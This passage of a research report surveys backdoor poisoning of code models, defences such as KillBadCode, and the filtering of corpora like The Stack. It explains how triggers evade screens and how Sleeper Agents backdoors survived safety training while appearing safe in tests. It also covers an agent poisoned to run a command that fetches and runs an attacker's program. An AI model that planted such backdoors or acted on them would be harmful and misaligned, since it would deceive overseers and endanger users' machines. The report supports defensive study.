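The second line contains an odd word, "teapot". Deleting it gives the first line and lowers the cross-entropy by 1.33. Deleting "price" instead gives the third line and raises the cross-entropy, so only "teapot" looks suspicious.

Clean code contains odd words too, so the method adds up how much deleting each word lowers the cross-entropy across all functions. If "zebra" appears in three clean functions and deleting it lowers the cross-entropy by 2 each time, its total is 6. If "teapot" appears in 200 poisoned functions like the one above, its total is about 267.

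The idea for KillBadCode came from ONION, a method for finding triggers in the inputs to a trained text model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes ONION as deleting each word in turn and scoring it by how far the perplexity falls. Because ONION scores each sample separately, it cannot distinguish a trigger from a harmless but unusual word. The KillBadCode team adapted ONION to screen training data, using CodeLlama, an open code model with 7 billion weights.

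The team also tried replacing KillBadCode's n-gram model with larger models, which did worse. On one poisoned fault-detection dataset, the n-gram model caught all the poison in 20 minutes with a false positive rate of 3.81%. CodeBERT took six and a half hours, caught 59.87% of the poison and wrongly flagged 65.24% of the clean code. CodeLlama caught all the poison but wrongly flagged 92.87% of the clean code and took more than 21 hours. The team attributes this to large models using the whole sample for each prediction, so that one odd token makes little difference.

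### Recall, running time and lost code in 20 scenarios

The main tests used five kinds of trigger on each of four tasks (fault detection, duplicate code detection, code search and code repair), all at a poisoning rate of 1%. The table shows the average of the 20 results and the total time for one pass over all four datasets.

| Screen | Recall | Clean code wrongly flagged | Time for four datasets |
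|---|---|---|---|
| KillBadCode | 100% | 6.8% | 1 h 29 min |
| Spectral signatures | 8.9% | 7.1% | 37 h 31 min |
| Activation clustering | 30.5% | 29.5% | 37 h 40 min |
| ONION | 31.5% | 71.3% | 115 h 20 min |

Spectral signatures discarded about as much clean code as KillBadCode but caught far fewer poisoned samples. ONION flagged a larger share of the clean samples than of the poisoned ones in all 20 scenarios. The team also tested a fourth method, CodeDetector, which they had to rebuild from its published description. It performed poorly, and they left it out of the main comparison because its original developers had not checked the rebuilt version.

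KillBadCode may not save time for a builder who already has a model trained on the suspect data. On the fault-detection data, it took 20 minutes, while spectral signatures took 3 minutes once the model was trained.

KillBadCode's false positive rate ranged from 0.53% to 23.43%. The paper's abstract gives an average of 8.30%, but the 20 results average 6.8%. Removing triggers that rename a variable discarded the most clean code. In code search, removing about 2,500 functions poisoned this way also discarded roughly 50,600 clean ones. The paper also reports precision of 78% or more in every scenario, which cannot be right at a poisoning rate of 1%. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 10%, precision would be about 9%.

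To recover some of the lost code, the team suggests training a model on the screened data, using it to label the discarded samples, and restoring those whose recorded label matches the prediction. The team says this lowered the false positive rate but gives no figures, and it requires another round of training.

Retraining CodeBERT on the screened data cut the average attack success rate from 99.24% to 33.53% in fault detection, from 100% to 4.00% in finding duplicates, and from 100% to 3.82% in code repair. The fault detection rate is close to the 30.82% for a clean model, which often mislabels faulty code even without a backdoor. In code search, the average rank of code containing the trigger fell from the top 5% of results to just below the middle. Performance on ordinary inputs stayed within 0.3 points of the unscreened models on every task, although the fault detectors were nearly two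 points less accurate than one trained on clean data.

In code repair, one backdoor still worked on 15.18% of triggered inputs after screening, which is hard to reconcile with perfect recall. The target output was a fixed piece of code that clean models never wrote, so the rate should have been zero if screening had removed every poisoned sample.

### What has to be true of the data

KillBadCode needs code that someone already trusts. Its performance stopped improving at about 2,000 clean samples, and with fewer it caught less poison and flagged more clean code. The samples can come from outside the dataset being screened. In one test, this raised the false positive rate from 2.50% to 3.81% and left recall at 100%. People could review 2,000 samples by hand, but the team took theirs from public benchmarks, which consist largely of mined code.

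The screen's performance also depends heavily on its tokeniser, the program that splits code into tokens. When the team replaced CodeLlama's tokeniser with CodeBERT's, average recall on the fault-detection data fell from 100% to 8.37%. The team thinks CodeBERT's larger tokens can hide a short trigger inside a longer name. The screen always picks ten tokens and discards the samples that contain them, even when the dataset has no poison, so a builder who chose the wrong tokeniser would see no obvious sign of the mistake.

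KillBadCode checks code but not comments, so it does not cover triggers in docstrings. It also relies on finding a trigger, which Improta's poisoned samples did not have. The team did not test it on code completion or summarisation.

The screen also requires the trigger to look unnatural. The team argues that natural triggers make weak backdoors, and found that a word present in 61.48% of the Python functions worked poorly as a trigger. It also tested two attacks designed to evade the screen with more natural triggers. Average recall was still 96.48% against one and 94.93% against the other. In code search, however, that left more than 140 poisoned functions in the data, and the team does not report whether they were enough to plant the backdoor.

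Very rare poison is also a problem, because a token's total depends on how many samples contain it. If only 20 functions contained "teapot", its total would be about 27. A common word would have a higher total, 30, if deleting it lowered the cross-entropy by 0.001 in each of 30,000 clean functions. The team tested only poisoning rates from 1% to 50%.

*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) provides some evidence of how well screening works with less poison. It tested KillBadCode, spectral signatures and activation clustering on code retrievers, which search a collection for examples to give a code model. With only ten poisoned samples, the screens detected essentially none of the attacks. When the older attacks used more poison, KillBadCode detected all the poisoned samples for two of the three search words tested. It failed to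 identify the study's own triggers.

### Triggers in the style of the code

*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested triggers that change the style of code without changing what it does. With 5% of the data poisoned, these backdoors worked on more than 93% of triggered inputs in all four tasks tested on CodeBERT.

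Four screens, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, caught an average of 18.39% of the restyled poisoned samples on CodeT5, compared with 52% to 66% for three older attacks. On StarCoder, a larger model with 3 billion weights, they caught 21.14%, compared with 54% to 62%. Two groups of ten human reviewers caught 42% and 50% of the restyled samples, but 92% and 100% of those with dead code.

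Ye and colleagues did not test KillBadCode or ONION. Both flag individual tokens that don't fit, so they would probably have trouble detecting a change of style that uses only ordinary tokens.

The study also tried to remove the triggers by converting all the training code to a uniform style. This worked only if the style rules happened to cover the feature the attacker had used. In one test, the right rule cut the attack success rate from 89.09% to 7.15%, while an unrelated rule left it at 88.95%. A rule that imposed the attacker's style on all the code raised it to 99.23%.

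Asking a language model to rewrite each sample in a standard style depended less on luck. Across ten language models, rewriting disrupted 48% to 77% of the style triggers, compared with at least 78% of the older kinds of trigger. Ye and colleagues consider rewriting too slow and expensive for millions of samples. They suggest that builders instead record a corpus's normal style and check who submitted unusual code, but they tested neither idea.

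### Poison that protects a dataset

*Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a dataset's owner to poison part of the code so that anyone who trains on it without permission gets a worse model. The altered programs still run correctly. The method has no trigger or target output, so it is not a backdoor, and KillBadCode was not designed to find it. The study, which included three of KillBadCode's developers, still shows how much the screen's results depend on the kind of poison.

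The team altered 10% of 100,000 Java functions and ran four screens, including DeCoMa, which looks for patterns that occur together unusually often.

| Screen | Recall | False positive rate | Poisoning rate after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 6% | 8.9% |
| KillBadCode | 41% | 24% | 7.9% |
| DeCoMa | 54% | 43% | 8.2% |
| Activation clustering | 72% | 42% | 5.1% |

KillBadCode would have discarded about 21,600 clean functions to remove 4,100 altered ones. Fine-tuning on the original functions raised a model's score on a programming test from 31% to 38%, while fine-tuning on the altered set lowered it to 20%. Models fine-tuned on the code that remained after screening with KillBadCode or DeCoMa still scored lower than they had before fine-tuning.

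Static analysis couldn't distinguish the altered code from the clean code. Xiao and colleagues ran CodeQL, a widely used analysis tool, with 33 rules on 984 programs, and it gave identical alerts for the clean and altered versions. One rule flagged 4.3% of each.

Xiao and colleagues also trained CodeBERT to recognise altered code, using a dataset in which half the samples were altered. The detector flagged every clean sample, and its accuracy was 10.39%. Random guessing would score about 50% on a test set with the same mix, so the low score suggests that the training went wrong or the test set had a different mix, and it is weak evidence that a trained detector could not work. Xiao and colleagues say their results do not mean the alterations are undetectable.

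Automatic formatting did not remove the effect either. When asked to rewrite 500 altered samples, GPT-4 cleaned only 6% of them and CodeLlama only 7%.

### Natural backdoors

In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen and colleagues use the term "natural backdoors" for trigger-like associations that models learn without an attacker. These are usually weaker than planted backdoors. In fault detection, the triggers the team found changed 3% to 74% of the answers they were meant to change, depending on the model and the target label. In code summarisation, they changed 1% to 22%.

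The team deleted words from these triggers one at a time. Deleting the word that was paired unusually often with the target output in the training data had far more effect than deleting any other. Some natural backdoors also work on more than one model. The team trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5's code summaries and found a trigger in it that also worked on GPT-3.5 in 12% of cases.

The team, which again included developers of KillBadCode, tested that screen and four other defences against natural backdoors. One of them, CodePurify (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), cleans the inputs to a finished model instead of screening training data. It hides each name and statement in turn and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. In clean code, many parts have some effect on that confidence. If almost all of the change comes from one part, CodePurify treats that part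 as a trigger and has CodeBERT write a replacement.

Mu and colleagues tested CodePurify in 48 scenarios with planted backdoors. They report that it reduced the average attack success rate by 40% in fault detection, 40% in finding duplicates and 12% in code repair, compared with the best of four other defences. It discards no training data, but it has to run the model once for every distinct name and every statement in each input.

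The table shows how often natural triggers worked in fault detection before and after each defence. DeCE changes the training procedure to limit how strongly a model can learn a trigger. In unlearning, the defender searches a finished model for triggers and then trains it to ignore them.

| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Activation clustering | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
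| KillBadCode | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| DeCE | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| CodePurify | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Unlearning | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

KillBadCode made little difference here, as expected, since the data contained no poisoned samples for it to remove. Activation clustering helped two models and made the third worse. These results may overstate how well the screens work, because the team found the triggers in the original models and did not search the retrained models for new ones.

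Unlearning was the only defence that helped fairly consistently across all four tasks. It had little effect on ordinary quality in most of them, but it lowered code search scores by 2.5 to 4.6 points. It also works only on triggers the defender has found, and Chen and colleagues warn that a missed trigger could remain almost as effective as before.

ScanNBT therefore restarts the search whenever it stops making progress and excludes tokens from triggers it has already found. It produced more varied triggers than the earlier search method in about the same time, which ranged from roughly 15 minutes per target in fault detection to nearly six hours in code repair. It can search only for triggers made of names, so it would miss any in the code's structure or formatting.

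## What builders of open code corpora check before training

The screens described so far examined at most a few hundred thousand samples. A corpus for pretraining a code model holds hundreds of millions of files, and its builders mostly check for copyright problems, repetition, private data and junk. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) documents each step in preparing one such corpus, The Stack v2, which was used to train the open StarCoder2 family of code models. The steps include a malware scan but no check for poisoned samples.

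BigCode, a collaboration led by the software company ServiceNow and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, built the first two versions of The Stack. The third, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, came out in 2026.

| | The Stack v1 | The Stack v2 | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest code | 2022 | 2023 | August 2025 |
| Full corpus | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| After removing near-duplicates | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
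| Training set | about 200 billion tokens | about 550 billion tokens | about 4.9 trillion tokens |

Many developers reuse a corpus that someone else has already cleaned, so a poisoned file that one builder misses can reach several models. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) takes its repository code from NVIDIA's Nemotron corpora, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) also starts from NVIDIA's collection. *OctoLong* (2026) still draws on The Stack v2.

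*UltraData-Code* (2026) summarises the usual steps as identifying the programming language, checking licences and metadata, and removing generated code, sensitive content and near-duplicates. Lozhkov and colleagues estimate that training their largest model took about 3.9 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, but they don't report how much computation the cleaning steps took. Hugging Face doesn't report this for version 3 either.

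### Which repositories get in

BigCode took the code for version 2 from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, and used only the latest state of each repository's main branch. For version 3, Hugging Face crawled GitHub directly, using a list of every GitHub repository recorded in either Software Heritage or GH Archive, a log of public activity on the site.

Neither list required a minimum number of stars, although Hugging Face skipped forks (copies of other people's repositories) with fewer than five. The published preview of the training set begins with repositories that have no stars. The training set includes at least one file from 173 million (77%) of the 224 million repositories crawled. An attacker with an ordinary-looking repository would therefore have a good chance of getting a file included.

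Taking only the main branch happens to give some protection to repositories an attacker doesn't control, because an outsider's change reaches that branch only if a maintainer accepts it. StarCoder2's separate collection of proposed changes had a similar safeguard, since BigCode dropped proposals that nobody had approved or merged. Discussion threads were more open to outsiders, because BigCode kept those with at least two participants and shorter ones with a single author. The threads supplied about 11 billion tokens.

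Some builders select repositories by popularity. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) required at least ten stars for repositories in its own crawl. This may not improve the model much, since *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) cites earlier evidence that selecting by stars or forks is ineffective.

GitHub stars can also be bought. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) analyzes activity on the site from July 2019 to December 2024 using StarScout, a tool that looks for accounts that star one repository and then become inactive, and for groups of accounts that star the same repositories within short periods. The tool found 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that had apparently run campaigns to collect them. It also detected 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that others had already confirmed.

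Sellers usually offer GitHub stars in lots of 50 or 100, so the smallest common purchase is five times the ten-star threshold in *daVinci-LLM*. StarScout excludes repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, so it can't measure how common cheating is near that threshold. Most of the fake stars it found promoted short-lived repositories that tricked people into running malware. GitHub may delete such a repository within weeks, but a corpus that has already copied it will keep the files.

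*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) also used a language model to screen repositories. It started with about 23,000 candidates and excluded unsuitable ones based on each repository's introductory README file. The repository's owner writes that file, so it is poor evidence about an attacker's code. A model then filtered 6 million accepted changes for quality, using both the changed code and the description of each change. This filter might catch crudely poisoned code, though its purpose was to find low-quality changes.

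### Licences and the origin of files

GH Archive had no licence information for 96.93% of the repositories in The Stack v2. BigCode therefore ran ScanCode, a tool that recognises licence texts, and applied each licence it found to the other files in the same part of the repository. BigCode kept files with a permissive licence or no licence, and removed commercially licensed code and code under copyleft licences, which require derived software to carry the same terms. An attacker can choose a permissive licence or omit the licence, so this step does not block poisoned code.

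Tracing where code came from would be more useful after an attack, when a builder who distrusts one repository would want to remove all its code. Jahanshahi and Mockus compared The Stack v2 with World of Code, a research collection of the version histories of nearly all public projects. About 90 million of the 583 million files in The Stack v2 appeared in more than one project. For 67% of those, the dataset listed a different project from the one where the file first appeared. About 2.9 million files came from projects with restrictive licences but were listed as permissive or unlicensed.

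The full version of The Stack v3 lists every repository that contains an identical copy of a file and gives near-copies a shared group number. A builder who has found one poisoned file could use these records to find its copies and near-copies, but the records do not help to find the first poisoned file.

### Near-duplicates

Both recent versions of The Stack remove files that are nearly the same. The program breaks each file into overlapping sequences of five tokens and estimates how many sequences two files share:

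similarity = sequences in both files ÷ distinct sequences in either file

Suppose two files each contain 1,000 distinct sequences and share 900 of them. Together they contain 1,100 distinct sequences, so their similarity is 900 ÷ 1,100, or 82%. This is above the 70% threshold, so the builder would keep only one of the files.

Among near-identical files, version 3 keeps the one from the repository with the most stars, using forks, licence and repository age to break ties. A lightly altered copy of a popular file would therefore usually be removed and the clean original kept. This is probably the strongest accidental defence in the pipeline, though fake stars could cause the clean file to be removed instead. Deduplication would also reduce near-copies of the same poisoned file to one, as might have happened to the 160 poisoned files in the TrojanPuzzle experiments.

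The Stack v2 lost 52% of its volume at this step, and version 3 lost only 13%. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news article about the release, reports that a bug made version 2 discard more files than its builders intended, which may explain part of the difference.

Removing duplicates can also improve a model, so a builder would do it even without the threat of an attack. According to *CIDR* (2026), which introduces a dataset of industrial code, an earlier Python dataset showed that deduplication was critical for competitive results in code generation.

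### Personal data and secrets

StarPII, a small model trained to recognise personal data, finds names, email addresses, passwords, access keys and network addresses in code. BigCode and Hugging Face replace them with placeholders and keep the rest of the file.

Replacing personal data before training might weaken some targeted backdoors. In the 2021 attack on code completion, the text that identified a victim could be an author's name or a copyright notice. If the builder replaces the name, the model cannot learn to react to it. *Priming Base Models* also strips licence headers, where copyright notices usually appear, and drops whole repositories that contain secrets such as cloud access keys. None of this affects a trigger made of ordinary code, and Hugging Face warns that StarPII misses some personal data.

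Developers can also ask for their code to be left out. Before training StarCoder2, BigCode removed 22,066 files from 1,561 repositories for this reason.

### Malware scans

Malware scanning is the step closest to a search for poison. BigCode reports that it removed some files flagged as malicious from version 1.2 of *The Stack*, but that the removal was not exhaustive. For StarCoder2, it ran ClamAV, a free antivirus program that compares files with patterns from known malware. BigCode added patterns from another supplier, except those with a high risk of false alarms.

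The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, about one in 11,000. It covered source code, proposed changes, notebooks and discussion threads, but not the separately collected documentation. Even if every match had been a false alarm, the scan would have removed only a negligible share of the clean code.

An antivirus scan would probably miss nearly all the poisoned samples in the experiments on code models, because dead code, misleading docstrings and insecure settings are not malware. The scan could help if an attacker put known malware in the training files to teach the model to write it.

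Hugging Face lists no malware scan among the steps for The Stack v3, the newest and largest version, although the previous version had a documented one. It warns that the corpus may contain malicious code and that people could use models trained on it to produce malware.

### Quality filters

The rules for The Stack v2 remove files with more than 100,000 lines, very long lines or few letters, as well as automatically generated files and large blocks of encoded data. Fifteen volunteers looked at samples from about 1,000 file types and excluded 130 of them. Hugging Face uses nearly the same rules for version 3, and *MidTool* (2026) adapts several of them from the original StarCoder.

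These filters remove very different amounts from different languages. Version 2 contained 56.9 million Python files after near-duplicate removal, and all the later steps together removed only 1.3% of them, leaving 56.2 million in the training set for the largest StarCoder2 model. The number of HTML files fell from 90.2 million to 5.2 million, partly because BigCode limited how much HTML it used.

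A poisoned Python file that looked like normal code would therefore usually pass these checks. Most of the poisoned samples in the experiments were real code with small edits, which would rarely change line lengths or the share of characters that are letters. The rule against encoded data might catch some disguised code, but BigCode included it to remove data files.

Other filters use a trained model to judge quality. The *daVinci-LLM* team passed its code through a filter from another open project, OpenCoder, which uses a lightweight model to remove uninformative files. BigCode filtered questions and answers from the programming site Stack Overflow by having a language model with 70 billion parameters rate 20,000 examples, then training a much smaller model to score the other 11 million questions. This saves a lot of computing, but the small model learns to judge only the qualities that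 the large one rated. A poisoned sample with clear, well-formatted code could score highly.

### Old vulnerabilities that stayed in

Jahanshahi and Mockus also used World of Code to look for known faults in The Stack v2. They identified each file by a hash of its contents and checked whether any project had later changed it. If the commit message for the change mentioned a fix, they counted the older version as faulty. They also searched the commit messages for CVE numbers, which identify publicly catalogued security vulnerabilities.

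They examined a smaller, more thoroughly filtered version of the corpus, with 87 million files. About 10% of the files had newer versions, and about 14% of those updates were bug fixes. For 19,944 files, or one in 4,400, the newer version came from a commit whose message named a known vulnerability. These messages named 6,947 different vulnerabilities. Half of the updates to files in the corpus dated from June 2020 or earlier, three years before BigCode's snapshot of the archive.

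The counts are approximate. Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 supposed fixes by hand and found that three were not clearly fixes. A change that repairs a vulnerability may also touch harmless files, and many repairs never mention a CVE number.

Nobody appears to have planted these faults, and their presence does not mean that a model has a backdoor. But they passed every filter even though a builder could have looked them up in public documentation. A newly planted fault would have no catalogue entry or later fix to identify it.

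Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest giving more weight to files that people have revised. About 58% of the files in the full corpus had never been revised, which may mean that few people used them. Files planted in a new repository would often be unrevised too. Dropping all unrevised files would remove more than half the corpus, and the two researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that unrevised code is worse.

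### Planted comments on web pages

It is easier to estimate how much planted material survives a real pipeline for web text than for code. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied comments an attacker might leave on other people's websites. Their results cover web pages, not code repositories.

To avoid harming real sites, the team worked on stored pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They replaced existing comments with short questions and answers that served an attacker's purposes. They then processed the pages with the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

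| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

Each share is a percentage of what remained after the previous stage. The final figure, 0.13% of documents, is small but about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

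The filters did little to single out the planted text. Pages with adversarial comments passed the last three stages 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the same kind of page with its natural comments. That is about a quarter less often, but Graf and colleagues report no significant effect. The filters seem to have rejected most pages because of the content around the comment, which may also explain why repeatedly rewriting the comments to suit the filters did not significantly improve survival. Removing duplicates made no difference either.

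The attack would not work through online advertisements, because the team found no text advertisements for a model to learn from among more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training, which can remove triggers. When Graf and colleagues tried this, a trigger phrase survived in only 6.7% of documents, while false claims in ordinary language survived in 65.3%. NVIDIA's code corpora include rewritten code alongside the originals, so any poison in the originals would remain.

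The team tested whether the comments changed behaviour by training small models on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor. The text was meant to shift opinions and had no trigger. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poison making up 0.001% of the tokens raised the preference for the chosen company from 52.5% to 63.7%. After the model was trained to follow instructions, the increase shrank to 2.3 percentage points.

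The 0.13% figure can't be applied to code, because a comment gets through only if someone else's page passes the filters, whereas an attacker can write a whole repository. Of the repositories crawled for The Stack v3, 77% contributed to the dataset, which suggests that repositories get through far more easily, although that figure doesn't show how many of each repository's files survived.

### Whether filtering only raises the number of documents

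Even a filter that removes most poison may not stop an attacker who can submit more. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, make this argument in a supplement to a study of how to measure the costs of backdoor defences. They call filtering a "constant-factor tax". If an attacker needs *n* documents in the training set and the filter has recall *r*, the number to submit is

submissions = *n* ÷ (1 − *r*)

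If 250 documents are enough, as Souly and colleagues found, an attacker would have to submit 2,500 to get that many past a filter with 90% recall, and 25,000 if the recall is 99%. Xu and colleagues do not consider either number a barrier at the scale of the web.

The argument rests on two assumptions. Each extra document must cost almost nothing, and the filter must treat each document roughly independently.

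The figures from Graf and colleagues partly support the first. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts on randomly chosen pages to get 250 documents into a corpus. But most of those pages have no comments, and an attacker who skipped them would need about 6,300 comments, roughly 25 for each one that reached the training set. In a separate count, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems (23%) let people post without creating an account.

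Graf and colleagues consider this volume feasible with automated posting, but they give no price and did not post anything on live sites. Their planted comments replaced comments that site owners had already allowed, so the estimate leaves out moderation and spam filters. They acknowledge that bot protections could reduce the number of usable pages. The published figures make it plausible that extra comments are cheap, but don't show that they cost almost nothing.

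How hard it is to poison a code corpus depends on how the builder selects repositories. An attacker can add another file to an accepted repository with very little effort, and The Stack v3 accepts repositories without stars. If a builder requires stars, the attacker must earn or buy them for every new repository. Putting all the poisoned files in one repository takes less effort but makes them easier to remove together.

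The assumption of independence is weaker. It is reasonable for a quality filter that judges each page separately, and the similar survival rates of natural and adversarial comments are consistent with such a filter. But near-duplicate removal breaks the assumption because it keeps one file from a group whether the group has 25 copies or 2,500. KillBadCode also combines evidence across the whole dataset, so a trigger that appears in more files is easier to find. Submitting more poison can therefore hurt the attacker when screens like these are used, unless the extra samples have little in common.

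The formula is still useful for comparing screens that check samples one at a time. Xu and colleagues say no defence paper they surveyed reports how much extra poison its filter would force an attacker to submit. At the 58% recall that Improta measured for Semgrep, an attacker would need to submit 2.4 times as many poisoned samples to get the same number past the screen. At 99% recall, the attacker would need a hundred times as many, but no screen tested on code has reliably reached that level across different kinds of poison.

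### Evidence of real attacks

In the experiments on poisoned code models, from Schuster and colleagues onwards, the researchers planted the poison themselves. None of these experiments documents an attacker's backdoor in a released code model. A few released language models, such as those Lasnier and colleagues studied, contain backdoors that their own developers planted as harmless tests, but none of these models is a code model.

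There is good evidence for some of the conditions an attack would need. BigCode found files matching known malware in its corpus, and He and colleagues found malicious repositories with bought popularity. Neither finding shows that anyone was trying to influence a model, because the repositories were aimed at people who would download and run the code, and a malware match doesn't show why someone published the file.

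These studies document no attack, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened. The published pipelines have no step designed to find backdoors, and ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal them. Many companies also keep their training data private, which makes it harder for outsiders to trace suspicious behaviour to its source.

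## A coding agent backdoored through its pretraining data

Most of the poisoned models in these experiments wrote code or text that a person could check before using it. A coding agent also edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, so a backdoor in an agent can do harm before anyone has read its output. Most of the experiments poisoned the fine-tuning data, but an attacker who works through public text is more likely to reach the pretraining data. The developer then trains the model further on data the attacker cannot change, and the backdoor has to survive that training before it can affect a user.

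### Simple backdoors from 250 documents

In the pretraining tests behind their 250-document result, Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Larger models got more data, usually about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for making good use of a fixed computing budget. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

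The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by more than 50. It failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so about twenty times as much clean data gave no noticeable protection.

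Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without fine-tuning. It is also an easy target, since the model only has to produce incoherent text when it sees the trigger. They left open whether a more complex behaviour, such as a harmful action by an agent, would need more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a product.

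### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

In the loss formula given earlier, clean post-training corresponds to a poisoning rate of zero. The trigger never appears in the data, so training neither rewards nor penalises the backdoor. The backdoor weakens only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor faded slowly when they continued pretraining on clean data. The backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch its output from English to German. Its attack success rate fell from nearly 100% over at least 1,700 further updates. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they tested only three mixtures and found no clear pattern.

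In an earlier experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to behave well except when a trigger was present. Some wrote secure code for ordinary prompts but insecure code for prompts containing the trigger. According to the review *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such backdoors could survive further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from people's ratings, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they appeared safe in tests but kept the backdoor.

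Hubinger and colleagues also found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. But they planted the backdoors after pretraining, in training they controlled, so their result could not show whether an outsider's documents, mixed into a far larger pretraining corpus, would have the same lasting effect.

### From poisoned web text to a command-line agent

Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data can backdoor a coding agent in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained each one to act as an agent that answers requests by writing shell commands. The attacker in their scenario can add documents to the pretraining corpus, up to 0.1% of its tokens, but knows nothing about the model's design or its later training.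 All post-training data are clean.

The target output is a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the same backdoor could serve different purposes after the agent's release.

The team tried two triggers. One is a rare string that an attacker has to place where the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other is a kind of ordinary text found in the work of one chosen organisation, so the victim supplies it in their own request.

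For each trigger, the team gave the agents about 1,000 prompts and collected 32 responses to each. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one response contained the harmful command. A language model checked a sample of these commands and judged that 98.5% of those from the natural trigger and 93.7% of those from the rare trigger would have worked.

The table shows the model with 4 billion weights over the course of its training, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The success rates are averages over three training runs. The computing times are calculated from the hours and number of graphics processors the team reported.

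| Training stage | Data | Graphics-processor hours | Success, natural trigger | Success, rare trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100 billion tokens of web text | about 1,730 | 30.2% | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 144,000 examples | about 62 | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Preference training | 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers | about 3 | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 200 command-line tasks | about 36 | 92.7% | 10.5% |

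Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor much more effective. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model has learned to associate the trigger with the harmful command but has not yet learned the conversation format an agent uses, so it seldom produces the command. With the natural trigger, the backdoor's success rate right after pretraining was below 5% in two of the three runs and 85% in the other, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily have missed it.

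The two later stages had little effect on the backdoor. But post-training used about 6% as much compute in total as pretraining, and longer post-training might have weakened the backdoor further.

### Thirty-two tries and one

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 responses contains the command favors the attacker. The next table adds the average success rate for a single response, again after all training and at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

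| Model size | Natural trigger, any of 32 | Natural trigger, single response | Rare trigger, any of 32 | Rare trigger, single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend the looser measure by arguing that a released agent encounters the trigger many times across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. This argument is reasonable for the natural trigger, which appears without any effort by the attacker. Even on the stricter measure, the largest model produced the harmful command in about half of its responses to that trigger.

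The rare trigger was much less reliable, and more attempts would not help as much as the single-response rate suggests. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

The agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of prompts. On those prompts, it did so in about one response in six.

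The team also used different tasks for the two triggers. Requests with the natural trigger were for set-up work, in which downloading a script can be a normal step. For the rare trigger, the team excluded requests to download or install anything. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the difference in tasks.

The average success rate rose with model size for both triggers, but individual runs varied widely. With the natural trigger, the three runs at 1.7 billion weights ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Hu and colleagues expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable, but this is an extrapolation, because their largest model is far smaller.

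These figures all come from the stronger of two designs for the poisoned documents. The weaker design imitated agent transcripts, and in a 4-billion-parameter model it succeeded on 3.2% of prompts with the natural trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. The stronger design read as ordinary technical prose, which also gave a filter fewer signs to detect.

### What ordinary tests would have found

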